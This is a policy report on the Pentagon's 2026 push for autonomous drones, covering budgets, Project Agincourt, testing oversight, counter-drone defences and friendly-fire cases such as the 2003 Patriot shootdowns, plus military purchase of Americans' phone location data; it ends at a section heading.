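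The opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026) described the Drone Dominance aircraft as first-person-view drones in the smallest military size class. That implies a human pilot, at least until the final approach. The announced totals do not show how many of the drones will have terminal guidance, which largely determines whether they will work against an enemy with good jammers.

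Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists them among the major programmes within a $20.6 billion request for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, but does not give their cost separately or explain how they would select targets. Their degree of autonomy matters because the nearest human supervisor may be a fighter pilot who is also flying an aircraft and avoiding enemy fire. The pilot could approve an occasional attack but could hardly steer several jets by hand.

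The Pentagon has published much less about how these systems perform in tests. The head of its drone group told senators in March 2026 that his teams were "stress-testing the technology to define its operational limits", but his written statement included no results or failures. Outsiders can therefore compare the drones' prices but not how often they hit the wrong target.

### Where the $54 billion would go

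For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the small office that took over from Replicator. The group received $225.9 million the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026), so the request is more than 240 times as large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) noted that the increase would appear to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

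Other accounts describe a $53.6 billion request for Drone Dominance, which is nearly all the same money as the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists "Drone Dominance" as a $53.6 billion initiative, and the attached spreadsheet puts the whole sum in a single budget line under the group's name. DAWG's remaining $1 billion or so presumably belongs to the ordinary defence budget. "Drone Dominance" is also the name of the $1 billion purchase of small drones.

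Most of the $53.6 billion would not buy attack drones.

| Part of the request | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | 31% | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea and underwater |
| Defence against uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion | 27% | Protection of more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25% | Leased sites, containers and transport |
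| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% | Software with which systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | 8% | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy is one of the smaller items, but it matters most for human control. The money would pay for what the Pentagon calls "intent-based tasking", in which a person states a goal and the machines work out how to achieve it. The Pentagon plans to develop and test this software while using it with real systems. That should expose faults early, if someone other than the developers decides which ones are serious enough to stop the work.

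The Pentagon asked for the $53.6 billion as mandatory funding, which Congress provides outside the yearly appropriations acts. It would come through a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said this suited one-time increases and would give the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. The overview describes the sum as a "multi-year" investment, so comparing it with one year of DAWG's old budget exaggerates the increase somewhat.

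This route may also weaken Congress's control over the details. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains that the armed services committees, not the appropriations committees, respond to the instructions for a reconciliation bill. When Congress gave the Pentagon about $152 billion this way in 2025, it did not attach the usual explanatory report linking each provision to a budget line. If Congress does the same again, the only published breakdown of the drone money might be the five categories in the table. The request also puts the whole amount, including the money for purchases, in a research account for prototypes.

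Representative Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, objected to the approach at a hearing on the Air Force budget. He told officials he would put their priority needs in the base budget or the supplemental request for the Iran war. Other members supported a second reconciliation bill. By mid-October 2026 Congress had neither approved the 2027 defence budget nor advanced the reconciliation request, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which relayed a Breaking Defense report.

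That month Hegseth told an Army conference that he needed roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous systems. He was very probably rounding the $53.6 billion request, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice. The $53.6 billion is also reconciliation money, and Hegseth described his $50 billion as a one-time investment, much as Hurst had described mandatory funding in April. Oliverio and ExecutiveGov, however, treated the two figures as separate.

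Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refused the funding, the department would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov. A refusal would therefore not necessarily end the programme, though the Pentagon would need Congress's agreement to move sums of this size.

### From Replicator to a four-star command

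Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article, attributes Replicator's trouble partly to its lack of a permanent home and consistent funding. The Pentagon has since tried to provide both. In late 2025 it dissolved Replicator and moved the work to DAWG, under Special Operations Command, which oversees elite units such as the Navy SEALs. According to Holland & Knight (2026), DAWG was to lead on larger one-way attack drones, while the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, ran the Drone Dominance purchase of small ones. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Hurst called DAWG a "pathfinder" that would find the best technology and work on integrating it.

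The arrangement changed several times in 2026. In the spring, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Hegseth announced a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing command. By early July he had also ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

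On 30 September he went further and announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with powers like those of a military service. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army in armour. The project's leaders are Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed uncrewed systems for special operations. In October the Pentagon folded DAWG into a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, also under Special Operations Command, to support the project.

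West and Strasiser set out the timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers over buying and personnel;
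- by 7 January 2027, send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin its work.

The memo adds that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can delegate only powers he already holds, such as control over internal procurement rules and test ranges, and he cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. Even so, the project's leaders could start much of the command's work before lawmakers decide what limits to place on it.

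Accounts differ on how much Congress must approve. Vincent reported that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. Lawyers writing in National Law Review think the president can establish one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, much as Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. They add that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may still need legislation, and that the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. A Senate bill would create a similar command with narrower powers over procurement. Congress would keep some say on either reading, but might use it only after Project Agincourt had built most of the organisation.

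On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and other long-range weapons, by fiscal year 2028. That year begins on 1 October 2027, which is also the new command's target date. Some of these weapons could therefore reach units before the headquarters responsible for coordinating them is fully working.

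### The case for mass and speed

The simplest argument for attack drones is their low cost. The table compares approximate unit prices. The price for LUCAS is the reported one, and those for the three other weapons are calculated from purchase totals. The figures for the two missiles come from the Department of War.

| Weapon | Approximate unit price | Number for the price of one Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
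| Small Drone Dominance drone | $2,900 | 880 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | 74 |
| New low-cost cruise missile | $300,000 | 9 |
| Tomahawk | $2.6 million | 1 |

If the enemy shot down nine of every ten LUCAS drones and none of the Tomahawks, the US would spend $350,000 on drones for each one that got through, about a seventh of the price of a Tomahawk. This comparison overstates the drone's advantage, because its small warhead may only damage a building that a Tomahawk would destroy. But drones that are shot down can still be useful if the enemy uses expensive interceptors on them. Russia has used cheap Shahed-type drones to wear down Ukraine's air defences in this way.

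The war in Ukraine also supplies the main evidence for Hegseth's reorganisation. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), DAWG's director described Rubicon, a Russian unit with its own funding, central purchasing and training. He cited press and other public reports that Russia now uses drones to hunt Ukrainian artillery and supply hubs behind the front. Marks concluded that the advantage comes from how an army organises its drones as much as from having them. Hegseth made a similar argument when he announced the command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

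This is good evidence for buying many drones and for letting soldiers work directly with engineers. It is weaker evidence for autonomy, because Marks did not claim that Rubicon's drones select their own targets. The case for autonomy rests more on jamming and the number of pilots needed. A hundred piloted drones attacking together need a hundred pilots and a hundred working radio links, and an enemy such as China would try to jam those links at once. Software could keep the attack going with far fewer people. If the Pentagon waited until a war with China to develop that software, it would have to test it in combat.

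Replicator's record supports the argument for a central office, but it also shows that ambitious delivery targets are unreliable. The new targets are roughly a hundred times larger than Replicator's.

### Who tests and who approves

Project Agincourt combines work that the Pentagon usually spreads more widely. According to National Law Review, the military departments keep most of the money, but the portfolio office for uncrewed systems, under West, is to recommend how much the forces should invest in autonomy. The office is also to lead technology development and developmental testing, and to try out the new buying process. The new task force supporting the project would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

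Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults, while operational tests try out the finished weapon in realistic conditions. If the organisation that deploys a drone also runs its operational tests, it has an interest in the drone passing, because a failure would cause delay. Even honest testers might then make the trial easier by choosing a clear day, a simple target or an enemy with a weak jammer, and each choice might look reasonable on its own.

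Marks told senators that operators and engineers solve problems side by side, so feedback from the field goes straight into the next version. He would presumably say that this closeness makes the system work. It probably does help find faults, and soldiers using Maven got better software through a similar arrangement. But someone whose success does not depend on the delivery date should decide whether the remaining faults are acceptable.

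The senior review under Directive 3000.09 provides some of this independence, because its three signatories sit outside Project Agincourt. But one of the three officials who must sign before development is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would be reviewing weapons he wants to protect from budget cuts. The other two signatures are a safeguard against that, unless the deputy secretary waives the review. Most small drones with terminal guidance would not go through the review.

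At the Army conference in October, Hegseth told the project's panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away", and urged officials to find directives that he could change without new legislation. Directive 3000.09 is one such directive, and Trump had already ordered its revision. Oliverio did not report that Hegseth mentioned it, and many Pentagon rules on buying drones probably should be scrapped.

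Cheap drones remove the price of the weapon as an excuse for weak testing. If a drone attacked the wrong object in 1 per cent of its flights, testers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no such error in 300 flights. An error-free run of that length would therefore be fairly strong evidence of an error rate below 1 per cent. If every test destroyed a drone, 300 flights would use up about $880,000 worth of small drones or $10.5 million worth of LUCAS drones. The same number of Tomahawks would cost nearly $780 million.

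One series of flights would cover only one kind of scene. Ten series, in places such as forests, snow and crowded streets, would use 3,000 small drones costing about $9 million, less than 1 per cent of the $1 billion purchase. Range time and staff would cost extra, and testers would have to repeat at least some of the flights after a major software update. An error rate of 1 per cent across 340,000 drones would mean 3,400 attacks on the wrong object if troops used them all. The Pentagon can afford to measure the drones' error rate before it sends them to combat units, but the November memo's published milestones include no deadline for doing so.

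## Counter-drone and air-defence systems

American bases and ships need protection from other countries' cheap drones, which can arrive too quickly for a person to approve every shot. The US military has decades of experience with automatic defences from which to judge how well people supervise them.

### From detection to the next shot

A defence against aircraft, missiles or drones has six steps. Radar, cameras, microphones or radio receivers detect an object. Software combines the detections into a track, which shows the object's path and where it is heading. Software or an operator then classifies the object by its speed, height, shape and radio signals. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). The next step is to assign a weapon that can reach the object in time. The weapon fires, and sensors check whether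 the object is still flying. If it is, the crew or the software may fire again.

Classification errors are the most dangerous kind for friendly aircraft. An aircraft that does not answer the coded identification query may be hostile, or its transponder may have failed. Detection is difficult because a small plastic drone looks much like a bird on radar, so a radar sensitive enough to catch every drone will also show the operator many birds.

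Older defences can run most of this sequence alone. The Navy's Phalanx gun performs all six steps in automatic mode. On cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis combat system lets crews write rules in advance about the speed, height and direction of a threat. When an object fits the rules, Aegis can either wait for approval or fire unless somebody stops it, depending on what the crew has chosen. The Army's Patriot missile batteries have a mode in which an operator approves each launch and another in which the computer launches unless the operator intervenes. With all three systems, the crew usually chooses the mode before a threat appears, and that may be its most important decision.

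### What the Pentagon is buying

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) leads the Pentagon's work on defences against small drones. Hegseth created it in August 2025 and put the Army in charge. The task force set up a marketplace where military units can compare and buy equipment, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. It also signed a department-wide licence for a common command program, which gives units a shared picture of the sky and helps them coordinate their weapons. This software probably matters more for human control than any single gun or laser, because operators will use its display to decide what to shoot.

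The weapons themselves stop drones in very different ways.

| Weapon | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone or small missile | Hits the drone or explodes beside it | Stocks run out, and debris falls |
| Jammer | Drowns out control or navigation signals | Fails against a drone that needs neither, and may disturb other radio users |
| Gun | Fires bullets or shells | Short range, and missed rounds land somewhere |
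| Laser | Heats one part of the drone until it fails | One target at a time, and weaker in rain |
| Microwave weapon | Overloads electronics, sometimes in several drones at once | Short range, and may damage friendly electronics |

Coyote, a small interceptor made by Raytheon, is among the largest purchases. In late 2023 the Army planned to buy about 6,700 over five years, and in September 2025 it gave Raytheon a contract worth about $5 billion for interceptors, launchers and radars until 2033. Microwave weapons are at a much earlier stage. The Army paid Epirus $66 million in 2023 for four prototypes. The Army has also bought computerised rifle sights that, after the soldier chooses a target, hold back the shot until the software predicts a hit.

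The military uses jammers and several of AeroVironment's LOCUST lasers on the Mexican border. Officials say US forces there stopped about 300 suspected cartel drones between January and early September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). The Pentagon has requested $14.4 billion for defence against uncrewed systems, which would pay for many more weapons of all these types.

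### How much time an operator has

A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and appears on radar 3 kilometres away arrives in 60 seconds. If ten arrive together, one operator has an average of 6 seconds for each.

In practice the operator would have even less time. Suppose the software needs 10 seconds to establish a track. Suppose also that an interceptor must destroy the drone at least 500 metres from the base and needs 5 seconds to get that far. The drone covers the last 500 metres in 10 seconds, so the operator has 35 seconds to decide, or 3.5 seconds per drone if there are ten. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases, including a drone flying at 150 metres a second, which is about as fast as a jet-powered model might be.

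| Drone speed | Distance at detection | Time to arrival | Time to decide on one drone | Time for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 3 km | 60 s | 35 s | 3.5 s |
| 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 s | 175 s | 17.5 s |
| 150 m/s | 3 km | 20 s | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| 150 m/s | 10 km | 67 s | 48 s | 4.8 s |

Earlier detection helps the operator a great deal, and a second operator may too. Faster decisions don't always help, because the weapon also needs time. A laser has no interceptor to wait for, so it has 40 seconds to stop the ten slow drones detected at 3 kilometres. If the beam needs 5 seconds to disable each one, it will stop only eight, even if decisions take no time.

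These figures are a reason to give defensive weapons an automatic mode, but on their own they don't justify the Pentagon's exemption of supervised ones from senior review, because the three officials would sign months or years before an attack. A better reason for the exemption is that such a weapon does a narrow job close to the people it protects, and a long review could leave them without a defence. That reason is weaker for "networked defence", which the exemption also covers. The Department of Defense directive allows the weapon to be away from the base it protects, so its supervisor may be watching a screen far from both.

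A supervisor with 35 seconds to review ten tracks has 3.5 seconds for each, which is enough to read a label but not to check it. The supervisor can still stop the whole system, but doing so to spare one doubtful object would let nine real drones through. If the software could flag doubtful tracks and hold fire on them individually, a supervisor with one doubtful track among the ten could spend all 35 seconds on it.

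Most of the useful supervision happens before an attack. A commander can forbid automatic fire in the corridor that friendly aircraft use, above a certain height, or on days when no attack seems likely. The directive supports this by requiring controls that show trained operators what the system will do and how to turn its functions on and off. But these limits and controls don't help much if the software misidentifies a friendly aircraft with high confidence where automatic fire is allowed.

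### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Another battery tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the same batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and that the official review called Patriot a "substantial success".

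A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly. The Patriot crew relied on this wrong classification and believed a missile was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. They apparently lacked both sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

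Automation played a more direct part in the loss of the Navy jet. By later accounts, commanders had put launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When one battery's computer wrongly identified a ballistic missile, the crew received an order to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition pilots flew tens of thousands of missions. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, Patriot was likely to misidentify one eventually,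 even if such errors were very rare.

The panel also found that the IFF system "performed very poorly" and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. Better data might have prevented the deaths without any change to the automatic mode. The Army already knew about these problems. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

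SpaceNews reported in 2005 that the panel's main remedy was to give operators a greater role in choosing targets, and that the Pentagon still had to do more to limit the risk. Ordering this change is not enough, because an operator who watches a system make correct decisions for weeks gets no practice in overruling it. Training has to include cases in which the software is wrong, and the display has to show why the software labelled an object as it did.

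In a similar accident in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning Navy F/A-18 for a threat and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. At least one Navy ship still had both problems two decades after the Patriot cases.

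### El Paso and Fort Hancock

Late on 10 February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it about eight hours later. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to an airport about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

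The Trump administration blamed the airspace closure on a drone from a Mexican cartel. General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, had told senators in 2024 that more than a thousand drones a month crossed the border, but earlier crossings had not led to similar closures. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cites several sources who gave a different explanation. They said the Pentagon and the FAA were due to meet on 20 February about the risks of testing a high-energy laser, but the Pentagon wanted to use it sooner, so the FAA closed the airspace until the two could coordinate.

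An unnamed US official told NPR that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, the civilian border agency, use such a laser. The official said the agency had shot down a suspected cartel drone earlier that week, but that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon.

About two weeks later, the military used a laser to bring down a drone that seemed threatening near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The FAA closed more airspace.

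Nothing published indicates that software decided to fire in either case. LOCUST can track a target and keep its beam on it, but the reported failures were in identification and in communication between agencies. A shared record of the border agency's flights could have prevented the Fort Hancock mistake, and software that checked every track against it would have been useful automation.

The agencies then spent about six months on the testing and coordination they had skipped. They demonstrated the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. After a safety assessment, the FAA concluded that the systems did not increase the risk to the flying public, and the military agreed to coordinate future operations. According to Ryan, troops began using the laser in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. Suspected drone activity there fell by about 75 per cent,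 although officials acknowledged that smugglers might have changed their routes.

Congress has struggled to find out what happened. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still trying to make the Pentagon report on how it had coordinated with the other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

### Two failures in Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the Iran war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery like those of 2003, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident soon suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

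If they are right, a pilot made the mistake. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two fighters into Kuwait. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots are supposed to query the other aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, identify it by eye. New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about AI, but the published evidence does not show that an automated system chose the target. It does suggest that a frightened or confused person can make the same mistake as software.

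The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers and wounded more than 30 at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The Army's investigation found that no radar or other defence had detected it. Soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 am, but at about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear and they took off their protective gear. The drone came through the roof of their command post about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

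An automatic mode could not have saved the six US soldiers killed in Kuwait, because a weapon cannot fire at an object its sensors have missed. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, but officers interviewed by the Associated Press disagreed. They said two generals had gone ahead with the move to the port despite knowing it lacked drone defences, according to The Asian Age's *Iranian Drone Evaded Defences in Kuwait Strike That Killed 6 US Soldiers*.

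### Hegseth's memo on delay

Many officers would say slowness is the Pentagon's greater danger. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a five-page memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. He wrote, "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

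The memo covers four kinds of approval. For tested systems, it aims to cut the wait for permission to connect software to military networks from months to days or weeks. It orders a review of how units get radio frequencies. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo also sets the ten-day target for legal reviews and exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive review.

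Several general rules, which ExecutiveGov describes, change the incentives of the officials who approve equipment:

- They must treat delay as an operational risk and weigh it against the risk of using the system.
- They must use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government.
- They must give interim or conditional approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk".
- They must sign a written explanation for any refusal and send it to JIATF-401.
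- If they do not answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office.

There is a good case for most of this. A commander who sees drones over a base every week should not wait months while a second office repeats the first one's paperwork. Written reasons for refusal are also useful. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (Anews, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that Pentagon leaders had repeatedly rejected recommendations from American officers to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East. If those leaders had needed to sign their reasons, investigators would know who decided and why.

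Port Shuaiba is weaker evidence for speeding up safety and legal reviews. The published complaints concern the choice of site, ignored warnings and missing defences. No published account attributes the port's exposure to a stalled review, and even a quickly approved interceptor would have needed a sensor that could detect the drone.

The memo's main weakness is that an official who refuses must explain the decision in writing, while the published accounts mention no similar duty for one who approves. Under pressure, officials will often find it easier to approve. Hegseth could correct this by asking for each approval to include an equally short signed statement of the remaining risks and where the system has been tested.

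A corrected copy dated 5 November kept the requirement that officials record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401, but changed the route for legal reviews. The September version referred to a deputy general counsel assigned to the Pentagon's programmes for unmanned systems and to the deputy's help in coordinating a fielding review. The new version removes both references, and components must now send completed reviews to the general counsel's office through JIATF-401's own legal adviser, according to Vincent. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. They may be administrative, but they give a larger role to a lawyer inside the organisation charged with removing delays.

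The Pentagon's inspector general had already begun in April to evaluate how the services apply JIATF-401's policy on testing, buying and using these systems (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026).

### Whether an approval is valid at another site

Some test results are valid everywhere, so repeating those tests at each new site wastes time. For example, moving equipment from Arizona to Texas does not change how well its software resists hackers or how powerful its laser beam is.

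Some effects of counter-drone weapons also depend on where they are used. A jammer that causes no problems in the desert may disrupt radio users near an airport, and a laser that misses its target may hit an aircraft behind it. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs JIATF-401, has acknowledged that some options suited to the battlefield are "just not well-suited here in the homeland" (U.S. Army, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*).

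The share of alarms that are real also depends on the site. Suppose recognition software mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a hostile drone, and one hostile drone appears each day. At a remote test range where the sensors detect 20 harmless objects a day, the software raises a false alarm about once every 50 days, so nearly every alarm is real. Near a city, with 2,000 birds, balloons and hobby drones a day, the same software raises two false alarms a day, so two out of three alarms are false.

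How safe the memo is therefore depends on whether a move like this counts as a new "use case" or a "material change." The published descriptions do not make this clear. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, officials can cite the Pentagon's autonomy directive, which requires monitoring to identify when a change in the operating environment calls for more testing. This requirement also applies to weapons exempt from senior review.

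The border laser shows how an approval can be safely extended from one site to another. The FAA and the military used data from White Sands for a system they wanted to use elsewhere, and added arrangements to protect aircraft there. Under the memo, a local check of this kind could be short. It might cover nearby air traffic, other radio users, what lies behind the likely targets, and the number of harmless objects in the sky.

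### The law inside the United States

Shooting down a drone in the United States raises legal problems that do not arise in a war zone. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, and damaging an aircraft is normally a crime, as is intercepting other people's electronic communications. Section 130i of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, lifts these prohibitions for the Pentagon in certain cases. In those cases, Pentagon personnel may track a drone without the owner's consent, intercept the signals that control it, warn the operator, jam the drone, take control of it, seize it, or use reasonable force to destroy it.

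The military's counter-drone power applies only when a drone threatens a "covered" facility or asset. These have included sites connected with nuclear weapons, missile defence and military testing. Civilian agencies such as Customs and Border Protection act under a separate law.

In December 2025 Hegseth told commanders to use their counter-drone powers more freely. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that they may now act beyond a base's fence and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The Pentagon left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" so that commanders could judge each case. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) reports that the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can designate covered sites after a risk assessment and delegate that task, and that trained contractors can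 help operate the defences.

This flexibility makes sense for a base that attackers could watch from a public road, but it also leaves more to the commander's judgment when the drone's pilot may be a teenager or a journalist. The September memo did not widen the power. Existing rules for operations under section 130i still apply, according to the Pentagon's release, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

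The law also limits what the Pentagon may do with drone signals. Reading a drone's control link can reveal its pilot's location, and if the link uses Wi-Fi, careless interception could also pick up a neighbour's messages. Under the privacy rules that Congress added in 2017, interception must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Personnel may intercept communications to and from the drone only as far as a Pentagon function requires, and must generally delete the records within 180 days.

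Broad exceptions allow the Pentagon to keep records for longer if it needs them for one of its functions or to support civilian police, and to pass them to police on similar grounds. Smith reports that the defence law for fiscal year 2026 also allows wider sharing of information about drone activity with the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. A drone that follows stored coordinates may have no control signal to intercept, so methods that rely on one will work better against hobbyists than against a well-prepared attacker.

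## Surveillance of people in the United States with military AI

The military may intercept a drone's signals only to protect certain sites. It can learn far more about people in the United States by buying records of where they go, which phone apps and advertising companies collect and sell. Defence agencies buy these records without asking a judge first, and AI can now do much of the searching.

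### What defence agencies buy

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways that phone locations reach the market. Data brokers pay app developers to include code that reports the phone's position whenever the app has permission to read it. Brokers also collect data from the automated auctions for advertising space. The bid request can include the phone's advertising ID and coordinates, and a company can keep this information even if it loses the auction. An advertising ID is a string of characters rather than a name, but Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that many businesses link these IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers.

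The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the armed forces, told Congress in January 2021 that it paid another agency to buy smartphone location data from around the world. The vendor did not label the data as American or foreign, so the DIA moved locations in the United States to a separate database. Staff needed approval from the general counsel, the oversight office and senior leaders to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. The DIA did not say how many phones each search covered.

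At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the DIA's director whether the agency still bought Americans' location data without a warrant. The director said its purchases went through legal channels and followed the law, but did not answer yes or no.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also belongs to the Pentagon. Nextgov's *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024) reported that the NSA's director wrote in December 2023 that the agency does not buy location data from phones "known to be used in the United States". The agency does buy netflow, which records the connections between computers but not the content of messages. According to Techdirt's *Well, That’s Everyone*, these records include purely domestic internet traffic.

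Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* collects press reports of other military purchases. In 2020 Motherboard reported that Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid to search a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day, some of which include browsing history. The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

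The Navy bought access to "global" data through an advertising technology company owned by a military contractor, according to a contract that 404 Media obtained. The contract does not specify the type of data. A letter from Citizen Lab (2026), a research group at the University of Toronto, also lists the Navy among the users of Webloc. Documents from 2021 to 2025 describe Webloc as a tool that can follow up to 500 million devices and look back three years. Its seller, Penlink (2026), told the Committee to Protect Journalists that Citizen Lab's report contained "significant inaccuracies and mischaracterizations".

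Civilian agencies also buy similar data. The Department of Homeland Security's border and immigration agencies bought phone location data from the brokers Venntel and Babel Street, according to Resch. Citizen Lab cites an internal report that the department used Tangles, the social-media search tool that offers Webloc as an add-on, to compile dossiers on protesters. These cases did not involve the military, but they show that agencies can use such tools on people in the United States.

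### Cameras at the border and aircraft over crowds

Soldiers also watch people directly at the Mexican border. In April 2025 Trump ordered a military mission to "seal" the border. His order authorised the Pentagon to take control of some federal land for operations that include building barriers and surveillance systems, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's list *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*.

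The best-known AI cameras on the border are on Anduril's towers, which belong to Customs and Border Protection rather than the Pentagon. Their software detects people and vehicles and alerts an agent. In 2019, however, the Pentagon assigned troops to operate the border agency's mobile surveillance cameras.

The military also sometimes flies reconnaissance planes for civil authorities. During the protests of June 2020, National Guard crews flew RC-26Bs over several cities, including Minneapolis and Washington. The Air Force's inspector general later found that the planes' cameras could not show a person's identifying features. But an agency with purchased phone location data could start a search knowing only the time and place of the crowd.

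### Whether buying data is a search

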